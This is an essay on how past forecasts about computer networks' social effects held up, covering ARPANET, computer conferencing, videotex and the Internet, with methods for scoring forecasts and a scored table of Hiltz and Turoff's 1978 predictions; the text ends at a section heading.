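# How forecasts of networked computing's social impact held up, and what that implies for forecasts about AI

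## The networks people were forecasting about, and who made the forecasts

A computer network links computers, or people at distant terminals, so that they can exchange data and messages. Researchers in the United States switched on the ARPANET, the network from which the Internet grew, in 1969, and by the late 1990s a large public used the Internet for mail, news and shopping. Over those thirty years many people forecast what networks would do to work, friendship and politics. Some built the systems. Others worked for think tanks on government grants, for telephone companies or for consulting firms, while journalists, sociologists and critics wrote for the general public. Forecasts here include any public statement about what will happen, from surveys of experts to single sentences in magazines.

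### Terminals and the ARPANET

In the 1960s a large computer filled a room and cost far more than any household could afford. Time-sharing let many people use one at once from terminals, which had a keyboard, a printer or screen, and almost no computing power of their own. The computer switched among users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. Most early forecasters predicted a larger version of this arrangement.

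In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an essay for readers of *The Atlantic*, Greenberger (1964) compared computation with electricity and expected large enterprises to sell it through an "information utility". Shops would check customers' credit through a terminal and do away with most cash, a computer could run the stock exchange, and families would order from catalogues at home. Greenberger, a professor at MIT's management school, worried a good deal about whether the utility would be a regulated monopoly, as the telephone system then was, or a set of competing firms. Greenberger argued by analogy, without survey data, and gave few dates.

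Six years later, in a paper for a 1970 conference in Bordeaux, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1972) described a similar idea and estimated its cost. A home terminal, connected by telephone line to a time-shared computer, would give its user all books, newspapers, catalogues and airline schedules. McCarthy estimated that an adequate terminal would cost $500 to $1,000 by 1975, and that the hardware would stay too expensive for extensive home systems for about another five years. The paper was partly advocacy, since McCarthy also wanted pilot projects, common standards and laws against monopoly. Others expected little of terminals. *Rendezvous with Information?* (John, 2001) reports that a McKinsey consultant said in 1968 that the terminal would never become a fixture on the business executive's desk.

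The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded the ARPANET, which connected computers to one another. The network used packet switching, in which messages travelled as short blocks over shared lines and a small computer at each site passed them on. By the end of 1969 it linked four machines, three in California and one in Utah. The agency wanted it for sharing expensive hardware and programs. *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), which the network's main contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, prepared for the agency, reports that officials estimated in fiscal year 1969 that duplicated work more than doubled national spending on creating and maintaining software.

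In March 1972 Ray Tomlinson, who worked for the same contractor, wrote a basic program for sending and reading email because the network's developers needed an easy way to coordinate. *A Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1999), several of whose authors had built the network, describes email as the network's largest application for over a decade, and according to Elon University, it made up three-quarters of the traffic as early as 1973. That same year, the officials in charge did not envision the network as a communications medium, according to John, who draws on the historian Janet Abbate's research. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of the agency's computer research, had come closer in August 1962, when his memos about a "Galactic Network" described the social interactions that networking could make possible. He sent them to colleagues, as system builders often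 did with their forecasts, and they helped persuade the people who later controlled the budget.

Think tanks also made forecasts, with government money and a more formal procedure. In 1970 the White House Office of Science and Technology and the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, began a project on "technology assessment", which meant trying to work out a technology's side effects before it spreads. MITRE added a volume on computer networks at its own expense. For that volume, O'Neill (1971), in *A Technology Assessment Methodology*, spent six person-months gathering other people's projections and listed seventy expected impacts from a dozen sources, with loss of privacy as the worked example. O'Neill looked ahead as far as 1985 and emphasized two forecasting methods: scenarios, which are invented but plausible accounts of a future situation, and the Delphi method.

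### Delphi, and the conferencing systems that came out of it

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked largely for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. An organizer sends a panel of experts a questionnaire, which might ask by what year half of all homes will have a terminal. The experts answer separately and anonymously. The organizer then sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, with comments from the panel, and asks the questions again. This continues until the answers agree or stop changing. Anonymity keeps a forceful talker or a senior colleague from swaying the group, and repetition lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The panel can still agree closely on a wrong date, because the result is a summary of opinion.

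Delphi was used to make forecasts, and one of the first systems for group discussion by computer began as a way of running it. Murray Turoff, a physicist by training, worked at the Office of Emergency Preparedness, a small agency in the Executive Office of the President that handled strikes, shortages and disasters. The agency had about 1,000 volunteer consultants and, according to the journal column *Past and Future Emergency Response Information Systems*, hoped to draw on them without making them travel. *Delphi Conferencing* (Turoff, 1972) describes a trial in spring 1970. For thirteen weeks, twenty people around the country signed on from terminals whenever it suited them, entered proposals and comments, and voted on how desirable and feasible each proposal was.

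In 1971, President Nixon froze wages and prices, and the agency had to help administer the freeze. In one week it turned the Delphi program into EMISARI, the Emergency Management Information System and Reference Index. Users typed on teletypewriters connected to a single central computer by long-distance telephone lines (Living Internet, *IRC History*). *Meeting through your computer* (Turoff and Hiltz, 1977) reports some 40 terminals in regional offices and federal departments, and between 30 and 100 people in the policy meetings held over them. The government went on using the system for a truckers' strike in 1974 and a chlorine shortage in 1975.

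Computerized conferencing was the name for group discussion through a shared computer that stores the messages, so that members can take part at different times. A member types an entry, the computer numbers it, and anyone who signs on later receives whatever the group has written in the meantime. Computer-mediated communication is a broader term for any exchange between people that passes through computers, including private email.

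The Institute for the Future, in Menlo Park, California, studied the new medium on the ARPANET. Former RAND researchers had founded the Institute in 1968, and one of them, Olaf Helmer, had helped invent Delphi. With grants from ARPA and the National Science Foundation, its staff wrote a conferencing program called FORUM. *The FORUM project* (Vallee, 1976) describes 28 conferences held between May 1973 and December 1974, in which about 150 scientists took part. The conferences lasted from a few hours to months. In one, which the Institute arranged with Bell Canada, 35 researchers spent 21 days discussing whether telecommunications could replace travel. The telephone companies had their own data on that question. In a transcript that seems to come from the same conference, the chairman mentions 10,000 questionnaires about business trips.

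The Institute's forecasts about conferencing grew out of field trials of its own product. It presented them to sponsors and specialists in reports and journal papers, and to general readers in *An Altered State of Communication?* (Vallee, Johansen and Spangler, 1975), which first appeared in *The Futurist*, the magazine of the World Future Society. Vallee's paper reports about 1,500 user-hours for the 28 conferences, while the magazine article gives about 5,000 hours, possibly because Vallee left out demonstrations and system tests. According to *Learning the Limits of Teleconferencing* (Johansen, Vallee and Collins, 1977), articles in *The Futurist* and elsewhere enticed the Charles F. Kettering Foundation, an Ohio nonprofit, into trying computer conferences for its own program staff. Johansen, Vallee and Collins also warned of a considerable gap between the research and any practical use.

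Turoff meanwhile moved to the New Jersey Institute of Technology and, again with National Science Foundation money, built the Electronic Information Exchange System, or EIES. It opened experimentally in October 1976, and by the following March about 200 people were using it to send 3,300 messages a month through a minicomputer. Many reached it over Telenet, a commercial version of the ARPANET that Live Science's *Internet history timeline* dates to 1974. Telephone companies ran trials too. In Canada, Bell-Northern Research had some 80 people on a conferencing system at the height of a three-month test.

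Turoff's co-author, the sociologist Starr Roxanne Hiltz, studied how groups behaved on such systems. Turoff and Hiltz told the engineers who read *IEEE Spectrum* that they thought the medium might become "as omnipresent and influential as the telephone". They made the point partly with a scenario in which a manager called Joe is working from home, and his ten-year-old daughter signs on before breakfast to fetch his messages, including a colleague's proposal to cut his budget. In 1978 the pair published the book *The Network Nation*, which set out their forecasts at length and became the field's standard reference.

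### Text on the television set

Broadcasters and telephone companies had another idea for bringing networks into the home, using the television that households already owned. Teletext is a one-way service in which a broadcaster sends pages of text along with the television signal and the viewer picks one by number. Videotex is two-way. A telephone line or cable connects the television or a special terminal to a central computer, so the user can request any page it stores, order goods or send messages. The BBC began teletext broadcasts in 1974. The British Post Office, which then ran the country's telephones, opened its videotex service, Prestel, to the public in 1979, and in the early 1980s the French telephone administration began handing out free terminals for its own service, Minitel. In the United States, the newspaper company Knight-Ridder launched Viewtron in south Florida in 1983.

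Videotex needed heavy investment before it had any customers, so its backers relied on market surveys to estimate demand. A research firm would ask households what they would use and how much they would pay, or run a small trial, and project subscriber numbers from the results, often for a client already committed to the service. An early example is Paul Baran's 1971 estimate, for the Institute for the Future, of the demand for two-way home information services from 1970 to 1990. Baran's work at RAND in the early 1960s had helped originate packet switching. In 1982 the Institute published a long study of teletext and videotex for the National Science Foundation.

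Forecasts also came from people who were not selling a service, some of them working for governments. Simon Nora and Alain Minc, two French civil servants, wrote a report on the computerization of society for the president of France. Their word for the merging of computers and telecommunications, "telematics", was briefly popular in America after the English translation of 1980. The sociologist Daniel Bell discussed teletext in an essay on what he called postindustrial society.

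### The personal computer and the open Internet

Greenberger's utility, McCarthy's home library, EMISARI, FORUM, EIES and videotex all did their computing on central machines, which people used through terminals. The forecasters' ideas varied somewhat. O'Neill, for instance, expected that networks could spread their data over many computers by 1980–85, and McCarthy wanted competing service bureaus instead of a single supplier. But hardly any of them pictured households buying their own computers.

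Hobbyists and small companies began selling personal computers in the mid-1970s, and IBM followed in 1981. McCarthy (1987), in *Home Terminals Revisited*, called the failure to foresee them the biggest error in the 1970 paper, and repeated the point in a 2000 footnote: "I did not anticipate the PC". McCarthy's 1987 explanation was that although a terminal on a central computer was cheaper and needed less upkeep, a manufacturer who sells a computer passes to the buyer the risk that nobody will use it. The buyer, having paid, has a reason to learn to use it. Some people also like owning equipment, as they do cameras and stereos. McCarthy added that many home computers were still used mostly as terminals for central services.

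Personal computers made possible another kind of network that didn't need large-scale funding. In 1978 two Chicago hobbyists, Ward Christensen and Randy Suess, set up a bulletin board, a home computer that answered the telephone and let callers, one at a time, read and leave messages. Usenet began a year later among graduate students in North Carolina. It had no central machine. Each computer stored a copy of the discussions, which members sorted into topics called newsgroups, and passed new messages to neighbouring computers by telephone. Students and hobbyists built these systems for their own use and had no sponsor who expected a forecast.

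The Internet also grew because its rules for exchanging data, TCP/IP, let networks of any internal design connect to each other. The ARPANET adopted these rules on 1 January 1983. Some people thought the software was too big and complex for a personal computer, until David Clark's group at MIT wrote a compact version that ran on the IBM PC. Leiner and colleagues say the spread of personal computers, workstations and local office networks in the 1980s let the Internet flourish. By 1985 it served a broad community of researchers.

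### Groupware and the web

Once office computers were networked, software companies set out to sell groupware, which is software that helps a group work together, such as shared calendars, shared documents and meeting tools. Peter and Trudy Johnson-Lenz, two users of EIES, coined the word in the late 1970s, and the best-known product, Lotus Notes, went on sale in 1989. Vendors and market-research firms wrote forecasts for potential buyers, and business magazines spread them. Academic researchers, who from the mid-1980s called their field computer-supported cooperative work, relied more on observing offices that had installed the software, and they made some of the sceptical forecasts.

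Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, designed the World Wide Web to link documents across the Internet. It began to reach a wide public in 1993, when CERN gave up all royalties on it and students and staff at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that ordinary computer owners could use. In 1995 the US government handed over the last part of the Internet it still ran to private companies. By then newspaper readers knew what a network was, and the forecasting moved into the general press. John quotes a journalist at *The Economist* who predicted in 1995 that the Internet would eventually have greater consequences than the telephone and television, but lesser ones than the printing press and the car. A year later the sociologist Manuel Castells wrote that a technological revolution was reshaping the material basis of society. The historian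 Theodore Roszak dismissed the "information age" as more "journalistic glitter than social substance". These writers worked mostly in essays and trade books, and were paid by publishers and, in Castells's case, a university.

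## What it means for a forecast to hold up

The *Economist* journalist who ranked the Internet above the telephone and below the printing press gave no date and no way to compare the consequences of two inventions, so nobody can say whether the ranking came true. Greenberger's 1964 forecast about shops is much easier to check, and half of it was right. Shops started checking credit through terminals, but they still took plenty of cash at the end of the century.

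A scorer has to take most forecasts apart like this, and then decide what would count as each part coming true.

### Five kinds of claim

A capability claim is about what the technology will be able to do, or at what cost, such as McCarthy's estimate of the price of a home terminal. A use claim is about what people will do with the technology once they have it, such as the scenario in which Joe's daughter fetches his messages before breakfast. An adoption claim is about how many people or organizations will use it. The McKinsey consultant who dismissed the executive's desk terminal was making a negative adoption claim. A social-consequence claim is about what widespread use will change in work, relationships, institutions or politics. A timing claim gives the date by which something will happen, so it always accompanies another claim.

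Forecasters rarely made these claims one at a time. When Turoff and Hiltz wrote that computerized conferencing might become "as omnipresent and influential as the telephone", "omnipresent" was about adoption and "influential" was about social consequences. Some sentences contain all five kinds of claim. In 2004 Elon University asked experts about a statement that by 2014 engineers would have solved network security (capability), Americans would vote online (use), more than half of all votes would be cast that way (adoption), and turnout would rise as a result (social consequence). The researchers deliberately combined several claims in each statement to prompt discussion, but an expert who disagreed might have doubted any one of them.

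The layers also depend on each other. Online voting can't raise turnout unless people use it, and few will use it unless the system works. Suppose a forecast needs four things to happen in turn, and each has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. A forecaster can be fairly sure of each step and still be more likely wrong than right about the last one. Hardly any Americans voted online in 2014, so the part of the forecast about turnout was never tested.

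### Direction, size, date, mechanism and condition

Each claim in a forecast can be right in some respects and wrong in others. Computer viruses, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, are a convenient example because people forecast their spread and others later tried to count them through surveys.

In the early 1990s, anti-virus circles were arguing over the "Tippett Prediction" of runaway growth in infections. Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) mocked it as a forecast of infections "of galactic proportions" by the end of the century, and blamed the industry's marketing for hiding the true extent of the problem. Stanford University (2000) gives monthly infection rates from the security firm ICSA, which surveyed organizations every year from 1996. For each January and February, the rates per 1,000 personal computers were 10 in 1996, 21 in 1997, 32 in 1998,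 80 in 1999 and 91 in 2000. The forecast was right that infections would grow sharply, but if Virus Bulletin's paraphrase was fair, it overstated how much.

A forecast's mechanism is the reason the forecaster gives for expecting the change. Floppy disks carried about two-thirds of computer virus infections in 1998. Linux Today's *Study* (1999) reports that e-mail carried more than half in 1999, up from 32 percent a year earlier. Someone who had predicted a surge in infections because people would swap more disks would have been right about the surge but wrong about its cause, which matters when deciding whether to trust that person's next forecast.

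The data used to measure outcomes also contain errors. The 1998 survey covered 300 sites with 581,458 desktop computers, and ICSA claimed a margin of plus or minus 5.6 percent. Route Fifty's *Survey* (1998) quotes an ICSA official admitting that some respondents' answers could be off by as much as 50 percent. A tripling is large enough to show up despite errors of that size, but smaller differences between forecast and outcome don't mean much.

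A condition is an "if" that a forecaster attaches to a forecast. According to Pew Research Center's *Why Predictions Matter*, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool expected linked computers to create a free-wheeling communications structure but warned that interference by regulators would delay the benefits. In 1993 Howard Rheingold, who wrote about online communities, told *Newsweek* readers that they had the opportunity to build a "grassroots electronic democracy" if they kept their freedom of speech and the price of access didn't shut out everyone but the wealthy. His forecast is hard to score even when both conditions hold, because people might not take the opportunity.

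### Strict and lenient scoring

The strict rule counts a forecast as a hit only if the stated thing happened by the stated date. The lenient rule counts it if something of that sort happened eventually. Gordon Bell, who ran research and development at the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), predicted in 1960 that speech recognition would arrive by 1980. In a late-1990s talk that opens Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine*, Bell called speech recognition a forty-year problem and admitted that he was usually "optimistic by a factor of two". His forecast misses under the strict rule but hits under the lenient one because only its date was wrong.

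The strict rule treats a forecast that came true a month late the same as one that never came true. Under the lenient rule, almost any prediction that a technology will arrive counts as correct if the scorer waits long enough. Bell thought every prediction has at least an implied time limit, and most people who heard a prediction of speech recognition in 1960 would have felt misled if told that it meant the year 2000.

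The lenient rule also favours enthusiasts, since allowing more time can only help predictions that something will happen and hurt predictions that it never will. Forecasters tend to prefer this rule for their own work. Looking back on *The Network Nation* in 1993, Hiltz and Turoff named over-optimism about speed as the book's one major mistake, according to *The Network Nation Revisited* (Belson, 1994), an undergraduate thesis that checked their predictions.

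Some forecasts get no verdict under the strict rule. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, wrote in 1994 that copyright law "as we know it" would be dead in fifty years, so the deadline is 2044. And if a forecaster said "if A, then B" and A didn't happen by the date given, the forecast lapses, like a bet that both sides call off. (Logicians usually treat an "if" statement with a false first half as true. A scorer who did that would be handing out free hits.)

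### Eric Schmidt's warning about viruses

Eric Schmidt was chief technical officer of Sun Microsystems, which made networked workstations, and later ran Google. He warned about viruses in an interview with *The New York Times*. Elon University's database of predictions dates the interview to 1 January 1995, which looks like a placeholder. Cypherpunks' *MAN_iax* (1995), a summary of the day's newspaper posted to a cryptography mailing list, dates it to 4 September 1995. The eight-month difference matters because Schmidt's deadline runs from the day of the interview.

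Schmidt's warning has several parts. Schmidt expected viruses to be "an extraordinarily serious problem over the next few years", and said the problem "could touch all PC users worldwide" if a theory was right that nearly all personal computers would be on corporate networks or online services within two or three years. Schmidt also said that a criminal with a gun might attack one person but a criminal with a network could attack a million at a time, and compared this to an atomic bomb.

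The condition was not met by September 1998, three years after the interview. *Household Access*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), found that by the end of that year 42.1 percent of American households owned a computer and 26.2 percent had Internet access, or roughly 62 percent of homes with a computer. The survey left out offices, where more machines were on networks. But even if there were as many office machines as home ones, and all of them were connected, only about four-fifths of the total would have been online, and most other countries were behind the United States. By August 2000, going by the figures in ACHR News' *Most U.S. Households Have PCs* (2000), 51 percent of households had a computer and 41.5 percent had Internet access, or about 81 percent of homes with a computer.

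The attacks Schmidt described came soon after the connections. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described two of them to a House subcommittee. According to GAO's *Information Security* (1999), the Melissa virus e-mailed itself to up to fifty of each victim's contacts and reached more than 100,000 computers in the three days after the first confirmed reports in March 1999. One site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes. The ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. By 6 p.m. on the first day, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2000), a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University had received reports involving more than 420,000 Internet hosts. Nextgov's *Love bloomed amid bureacracy* (2000) gives an estimate of 47 million infected computers, about a hundred times as many, without explaining it.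 Even if that figure was ten times too high, the virus reached well over a million people.

It is harder to say whether this was "extraordinarily serious." ILOVEYOU forced companies such as Ford and AT&T to take their networks offline for hours, and it got into at least fourteen federal agencies. It overwrote picture, video and music files, and some Defense Department machines needed all their software reloaded. But GAO judged that it had corrupted relatively few systems, and many agencies reported no effect on critical operations.

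| Part of the warning | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: nearly all PCs on networks within two or three years | Not met | Close to met in the US by 2000 |
| If so, viruses could touch all PC users | Lapsed | Hit, roughly: ILOVEYOU ran only on Windows, which most PCs used |
| Extraordinarily serious problem over the next few years | Right direction; no threshold for "extraordinarily serious" | Hit for disruption, doubtful for lasting damage |
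| One attacker can reach a million people | No date given | Hit in May 2000 |
| Like an atomic bomb | No date given | Right about reach, wrong about destruction |

Schmidt was right about the direction and, more impressively, about the mechanism, when floppy disks were still the main route. The theory about connections was about two years early, but Schmidt had borrowed it. The forecast was weakest in its striking final image, which people were most likely to remember.

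### Traps in looking back

Vague wording makes a forecast hard to test. *The Network Nation* predicted in 1978 that computerized conferencing would have "dramatic psychological and sociological impacts" on groups. Belson concluded in 1994 that its impact had been profound, "as would any major shift in means of communication". If any major shift would have had such an impact, the prediction couldn't fail and deserves no credit for coming true. Licklider's 1968 forecast that people would "in a few years" communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face is bolder, but he didn't say how to measure effectiveness.

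Forecasts are easier to score when the question defines its terms. Elon University's 2004 survey asked experts whether a "devastating" attack would hit the country's networks or power grid within ten years, but didn't define "devastating". A later round with 1,642 respondents, reported in *Networking everything magnifies vulnerabilities and dangers*, asked about "widespread harm" and defined it as significant loss of life or losses in the tens of billions of dollars. People could still argue about "significant", but a scorer could look up the deaths and financial losses.

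People remember the forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. In 1984 Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky published *The Experts Speak*, a collection of mistaken pronouncements by authorities. It can't show how often experts are wrong, because it leaves out their correct forecasts. A collection of visionaries' best guesses has the opposite problem, because it leaves out their mistakes.

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is a much better source. In 2003 Janna Anderson and 65 students gathered more than 4,200 statements published between 1990 and 1995 by about 1,000 people, from prominent insiders to ordinary users. But the media of the time had already chosen whom to quote. The site's suggested starting point is a set of themed collections, including one called "Brief, Biting Predictions", so a reader who stops there sees a sample chosen for being quotable.

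The database's entry for Schmidt gives the gun and the atomic bomb as "the prediction, in brief" and includes the condition about networked computers only further down, in the longer extract. Anyone who copied the short version would make a conditional forecast look unconditional.

The most famous sceptical quotation in computing is poorly sourced. Ken Olsen, the president of DEC, supposedly told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer" at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, tried to trace the quotation with Fred Shapiro, another researcher of quotations. Shapiro found no record of it from around 1977, including in *Time*, which many retellings give as the source. O'Toole traced it to *The Experts Speak*, whose footnote credits a 1982 interview with David Ahl, who had wanted DEC to sell a personal computer.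 A 1984 account in *Popular Computing*, drawing on Ahl's memory, has Olsen saying much the same thing at an internal company meeting where Ahl's plan stalled. So the quotation seems to rest on the word of one disappointed colleague, and the setting is uncertain.

Olsen later called the usual reading of his quotation ridiculous. He had kept computers at home almost from the start, and objected only to a central computer running the household, down to what people took from the refrigerator. The fact-checking site Snopes accepts this explanation and rates the quotation a legend.

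There is some evidence on the other side. O'Toole found a *Business Week* passage from about 1983 in which Olsen expects personal computers to fail with business buyers, who needed shared files and machines that served several people at once. O'Toole found it only in a search excerpt, which still needed checking against the printed page. Bell, who worked for Olsen, also said in the 1990s that Olsen had predicted no market for home computers, but the story was famous by then and Bell may have been repeating it. The 1977 remark is too doubtful to score. The 1983 one, if it's genuine, is a proper sceptical forecast that turned out wrong. Users did want to share files, but companies solved that by networking their personal computers.

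Some forecasts help to bring about what they predict, and some forecasters intend this. Hiltz and Turoff, in a 1992 paper in Elon University's database, asked for "a view of what should be as opposed to what has been", and wanted policy to follow from it. Licklider's memos helped to persuade the people who later paid for the ARPANET. Bell described companies paying for a forecast of demand, then using it to raise the money to build the product. When such a forecast comes true, it may reflect the forecaster's influence more than foresight.

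A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. Schmidt enlisted three well-known security experts to help avert the danger. If the warning had prompted enough precautions, viruses might have stayed rare, and a careless scorer would have marked it as a false alarm. But anyone whose prediction fails can say that precautions prevented the outcome, so the claim needs evidence that people acted and that their action was big enough to matter. GAO's warnings didn't prevent what they predicted. After Melissa, its witness said the next virus would probably spread faster and do more damage. A year later, after ILOVEYOU, the witness told Congress that this had happened and listed precautions that agencies still hadn't taken. However, GAO was assessing its own forecast.

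### Why nobody can measure calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a fair test of forecasters who state their uncertainty, since a single 70 percent forecast that fails isn't necessarily a mistake.

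The test needs probabilities, but the network forecasters almost never gave any. They wrote "will", "could" or "in a few years". The spread of dates from a Delphi panel measures only how much the experts disagreed, and each expert may have been much less sure than the spread suggests.

Bets are a rare exception, because odds imply a probability. Bell bet Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, $1,000 at even money that the Web would have fewer than a billion users at the end of 2000, which is a sensible bet only if the chance of winning is at least a half. Bell added a bet at five-to-one odds that there still wouldn't be a billion a year later. If Bell was risking five dollars to win one, that implies a confidence of at least 83 percent, but if Negroponte was giving the odds, 17 percent would be enough, and Bell's wording fits either reading. Bell was right about both dates, as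 the Internet reached a billion users around 2005. Even clear odds may not reflect what a bettor believes. Bell also bet a friend that videophones would be in wide use by 2001, fully expecting to lose, as an encouragement to work on them.

A few forecasts aren't enough to judge whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent forecasts at 70 percent, there is about a 92 percent chance that between five and nine will come true, so a score of five is weak evidence about calibration. Forecasts about networks weren't even independent, because if households were slow to get connected, forecasts about home shopping, electronic mail and working from home would all fail together.

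Scorers can count correct forecasts, but the hit rate depends on how hard the forecasts were. Someone who predicted in 1975 that people would still use telephones in 1985 could have had a perfect record. A hit rate is therefore informative only alongside a judgment of how surprising each forecast was at the time.

### Questions for scoring a forecast

1. What did the forecaster say, and when? Is there a record from the time, with the surrounding sentences?
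2. Which of the five kinds of claim does the forecast contain? Each one gets its own score.
3. What observation would have shown the claim to be wrong? If there isn't one, it gets no score.
4. Did the forecaster attach a condition, and did the condition come true?
5. Did the stated thing happen by the stated date? If not, did something of that sort happen later, and how much later?
6. Was the forecaster right about the direction, the size and the mechanism?
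7. Would a well-informed person at the time have found the claim surprising?
8. Did the forecaster, or people who heard the forecast, help to bring the outcome about or prevent it?
9. Who picked this forecast out, and from what larger set?

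## Fourteen predictions from 1978, checked in 1994 and today

In *The Network Nation* (1978), Hiltz and Turoff listed fourteen things that computerized conferencing would do. Nobody selected from the list afterwards, so a scorer can check all of it. Hiltz and Turoff more or less invited a check by ending their preface with a request that readers imagine breakfast in 1994, with a coffee substitute warming on a solar stove and the day's news on a home terminal. In 1994, David Belson, a student at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, checked all fourteen predictions for his bachelor's thesis and reported that coffee drinkers were still loyal to coffee.

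All fourteen predictions contain the word "will", although the same people were more careful elsewhere. In 1977 they told engineers that conferencing "may eventually" match the telephone. In January 1978 Turoff, Hiltz and five co-authors sent the National Science Foundation a report, *Research options and imperatives in computerized conferencing* (Turoff, Enslow and colleagues, 1978), that turned many of the same claims into research questions. They called the idea of huge public use "only informed supposition at this time", and expected large social and economic effects in ten to twenty years. Research agencies fund open questions, which probably explains some of the difference in tone.

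### How Belson checked them

Belson wrote a short chapter on each prediction, using books, magazine articles, e-mailed replies and Usenet posts. The first prediction was that conferencing would be prominent in most organizations by the mid-1980s. To check it, he relied on a survey from Gardner Trask's 1993 master's thesis. Trask had asked 132 top managers, computer programmers and MBA candidates in New England how their companies communicated. Eighty had e-mail available and 43 had bulletin boards, but hardly anyone relied on either. Fewer than ten used e-mail to reach colleagues at any given level of the hierarchy. To reach people outside the company, 79 used the telephone and three used e-mail. Belson judged that computer communication was still not prominent, nearly a decade after the deadline.

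He then ran his own survey on the Web in March and April 1994 and got the opposite answer. Of 200 respondents, 144 named e-mail among the ways they most often communicated with colleagues, ahead of face-to-face talk (128) and the telephone (92). But people who filled in Web forms at that time were almost certainly enthusiasts, and more than half of the respondents were at educational institutions. Trask's respondents were closer to ordinary office workers, though they were few and all from one region. Belson sensibly gave them more weight and classed the prediction as "close, but no cigar".

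The thesis has the weaknesses of undergraduate work. Belson gives the number of bulletin boards as 10,000 to 15,000 in one chapter and 60,000 in another, without noticing the conflict. He also wanted the predictions to come true, and often wrote "unfortunately" when one hadn't. The thesis is still useful because Belson described the world of 1994 before anyone knew how the Web would turn out.

### The fourteen, scored

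Only the first two predictions have dates. For the other twelve, the strict column uses 1995, because the second prediction runs to the mid-1990s and the breakfast scene is set in 1994. A stricter method would mark all twelve "no date given". "No score" means it's hard to think of anything that would have counted against the prediction.

| Prediction, paraphrased | Kind of claim | Belson, 1994 | Strict rule | Lenient rule, 2026 |
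|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prominent in most organizations by the mid-1980s | Adoption, timing | Close | Miss | Hit, mostly as e-mail |
| 2. As widely used by the mid-1990s as the telephone was in 1978 | Adoption, timing | Close | Miss | Hit, about 25 years late |
| 3. A home pastime that cuts significantly into television viewing | Use, social consequence | Wrong | Miss | Partial |
| 4. Dramatic psychological and social effects on how groups communicate | Social consequence | Right | No score | No score |
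| 5. Cheaper than mail or long-distance calls | Capability | Right | Hit for busy offices, miss for most homes | Hit |
| 6. Major opportunities for disadvantaged groups to gain skills and social ties | Social consequence | Right | Unproven | Partial |
| 7. Dramatic effects on how centralized or decentralized organizations can be | Social consequence | Close | No score | No score |
| 8. A fundamental way to form groups around shared interests | Use | Right | Hit among people online | Hit |
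| 9. A large share of workers at home for at least half the week | Adoption, social consequence | Wrong | Miss | Partial, since 2020 |
| 10. A dramatic effect on the formation of political and special interest groups | Social consequence | Right | No score | No score |
| 11. New and unique types of services | Capability | Right | No score | No score |
| 12. Sizable energy savings, as communication replaces travel | Social consequence | Wrong | Miss | Miss so far |
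| 13. Dramatic change in social science research on human communication | Social consequence | Right | No score | No score |
| 14. Human groupings of almost incomprehensible richness and variety | Social consequence | Right | No score | No score |

Belson counted eight predictions as right, but five of those were almost certain to come true. Six of the fourteen predictions can't be scored. Of the other eight, two were right under the strict rule, both with qualifications. Under the lenient rule, four were right, three were partly right and one was wrong.

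### Six that could hardly fail

Four of the six depend on the word "dramatic". The prediction about organizations gives no direction of change, so a company could confirm it by using conferencing either to centralize all its decisions at headquarters or to delegate them. Belson found no clear result either way but still called the prediction close.

For social science research, he cited online romances, the spread of personal records and people who changed gender in chat rooms. These were new subjects for sociologists, but Hiltz and Turoff had forecast a change in the research itself. Turoff and colleagues had been much more definite in their report to the National Science Foundation. They hoped psychologists would run group experiments on conferencing systems, but admitted that this had barely begun. They blamed the software, which took years to write and would be thrown away after the experiment.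 "By 1995 most experiments on group discussion will run on computers" would have been a proper forecast.

The last prediction, about groupings "almost impossible to comprehend", is worded so that nobody could measure the outcome. Belson gave examples instead. Members of the WELL, a Californian conferencing system, held an online funeral for a prolific contributor, and users of a text-based virtual world argued over whether to erase a character who had committed a virtual rape. New services were also bound to appear, since any new medium brings some.

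Most of these six were loosely right. A reader who believed them in 1978 would have been better prepared than one who thought of computers as payroll machines, but couldn't have used them to decide anything.

### As common as the telephone

More than nine in ten American homes had a telephone in 1978, but fewer than half had Internet access in August 2000, five years after the forecast's deadline. Belson wrote that on current trends computer communication should match the telephone by the turn of the century. He made the same mistake as the forecasters he was checking, even though he had sixteen more years of evidence and the early growth of the Web to go on.

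The gap eventually closed, with about nine in ten American adults using the Internet in 2019 and 95 percent in 2023, according to Pew Research Center surveys. Hiltz and Turoff had allowed seventeen years for something that took about forty, so they were off by slightly more than the factor of two that Gordon Bell used as a rule of thumb for his own optimism. The outcome has since gone beyond their forecast. There were fewer than half a billion telephones worldwide in 1978, while the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024.

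Belson blamed the delay mainly on cost and on the medium. An office had to spend several thousand dollars on each system, plus the cost of software, wiring and training. A household needed a computer, a modem and a subscription, although it already had a working telephone. Many people found text on a screen impersonal because it lacked a voice or a face.

In 1992 the authors repeated the forecast without a date. Their workshop paper, excerpted in Elon University's predictions database, said that digital networking "will become as widespread as the phone". The 1977 version had no date either. Only the 1978 version gave one, and it deserves some credit for that, because a dated forecast can be shown to be late. The 1992 paper also conceded that most attempts to commercialize the technology had "fallen far short of the glamorous predictions", but didn't mention that some of those predictions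 were the authors' own. It put part of the blame on decision makers who thought about the technology through limited analogies.

### Cheaper than a stamp

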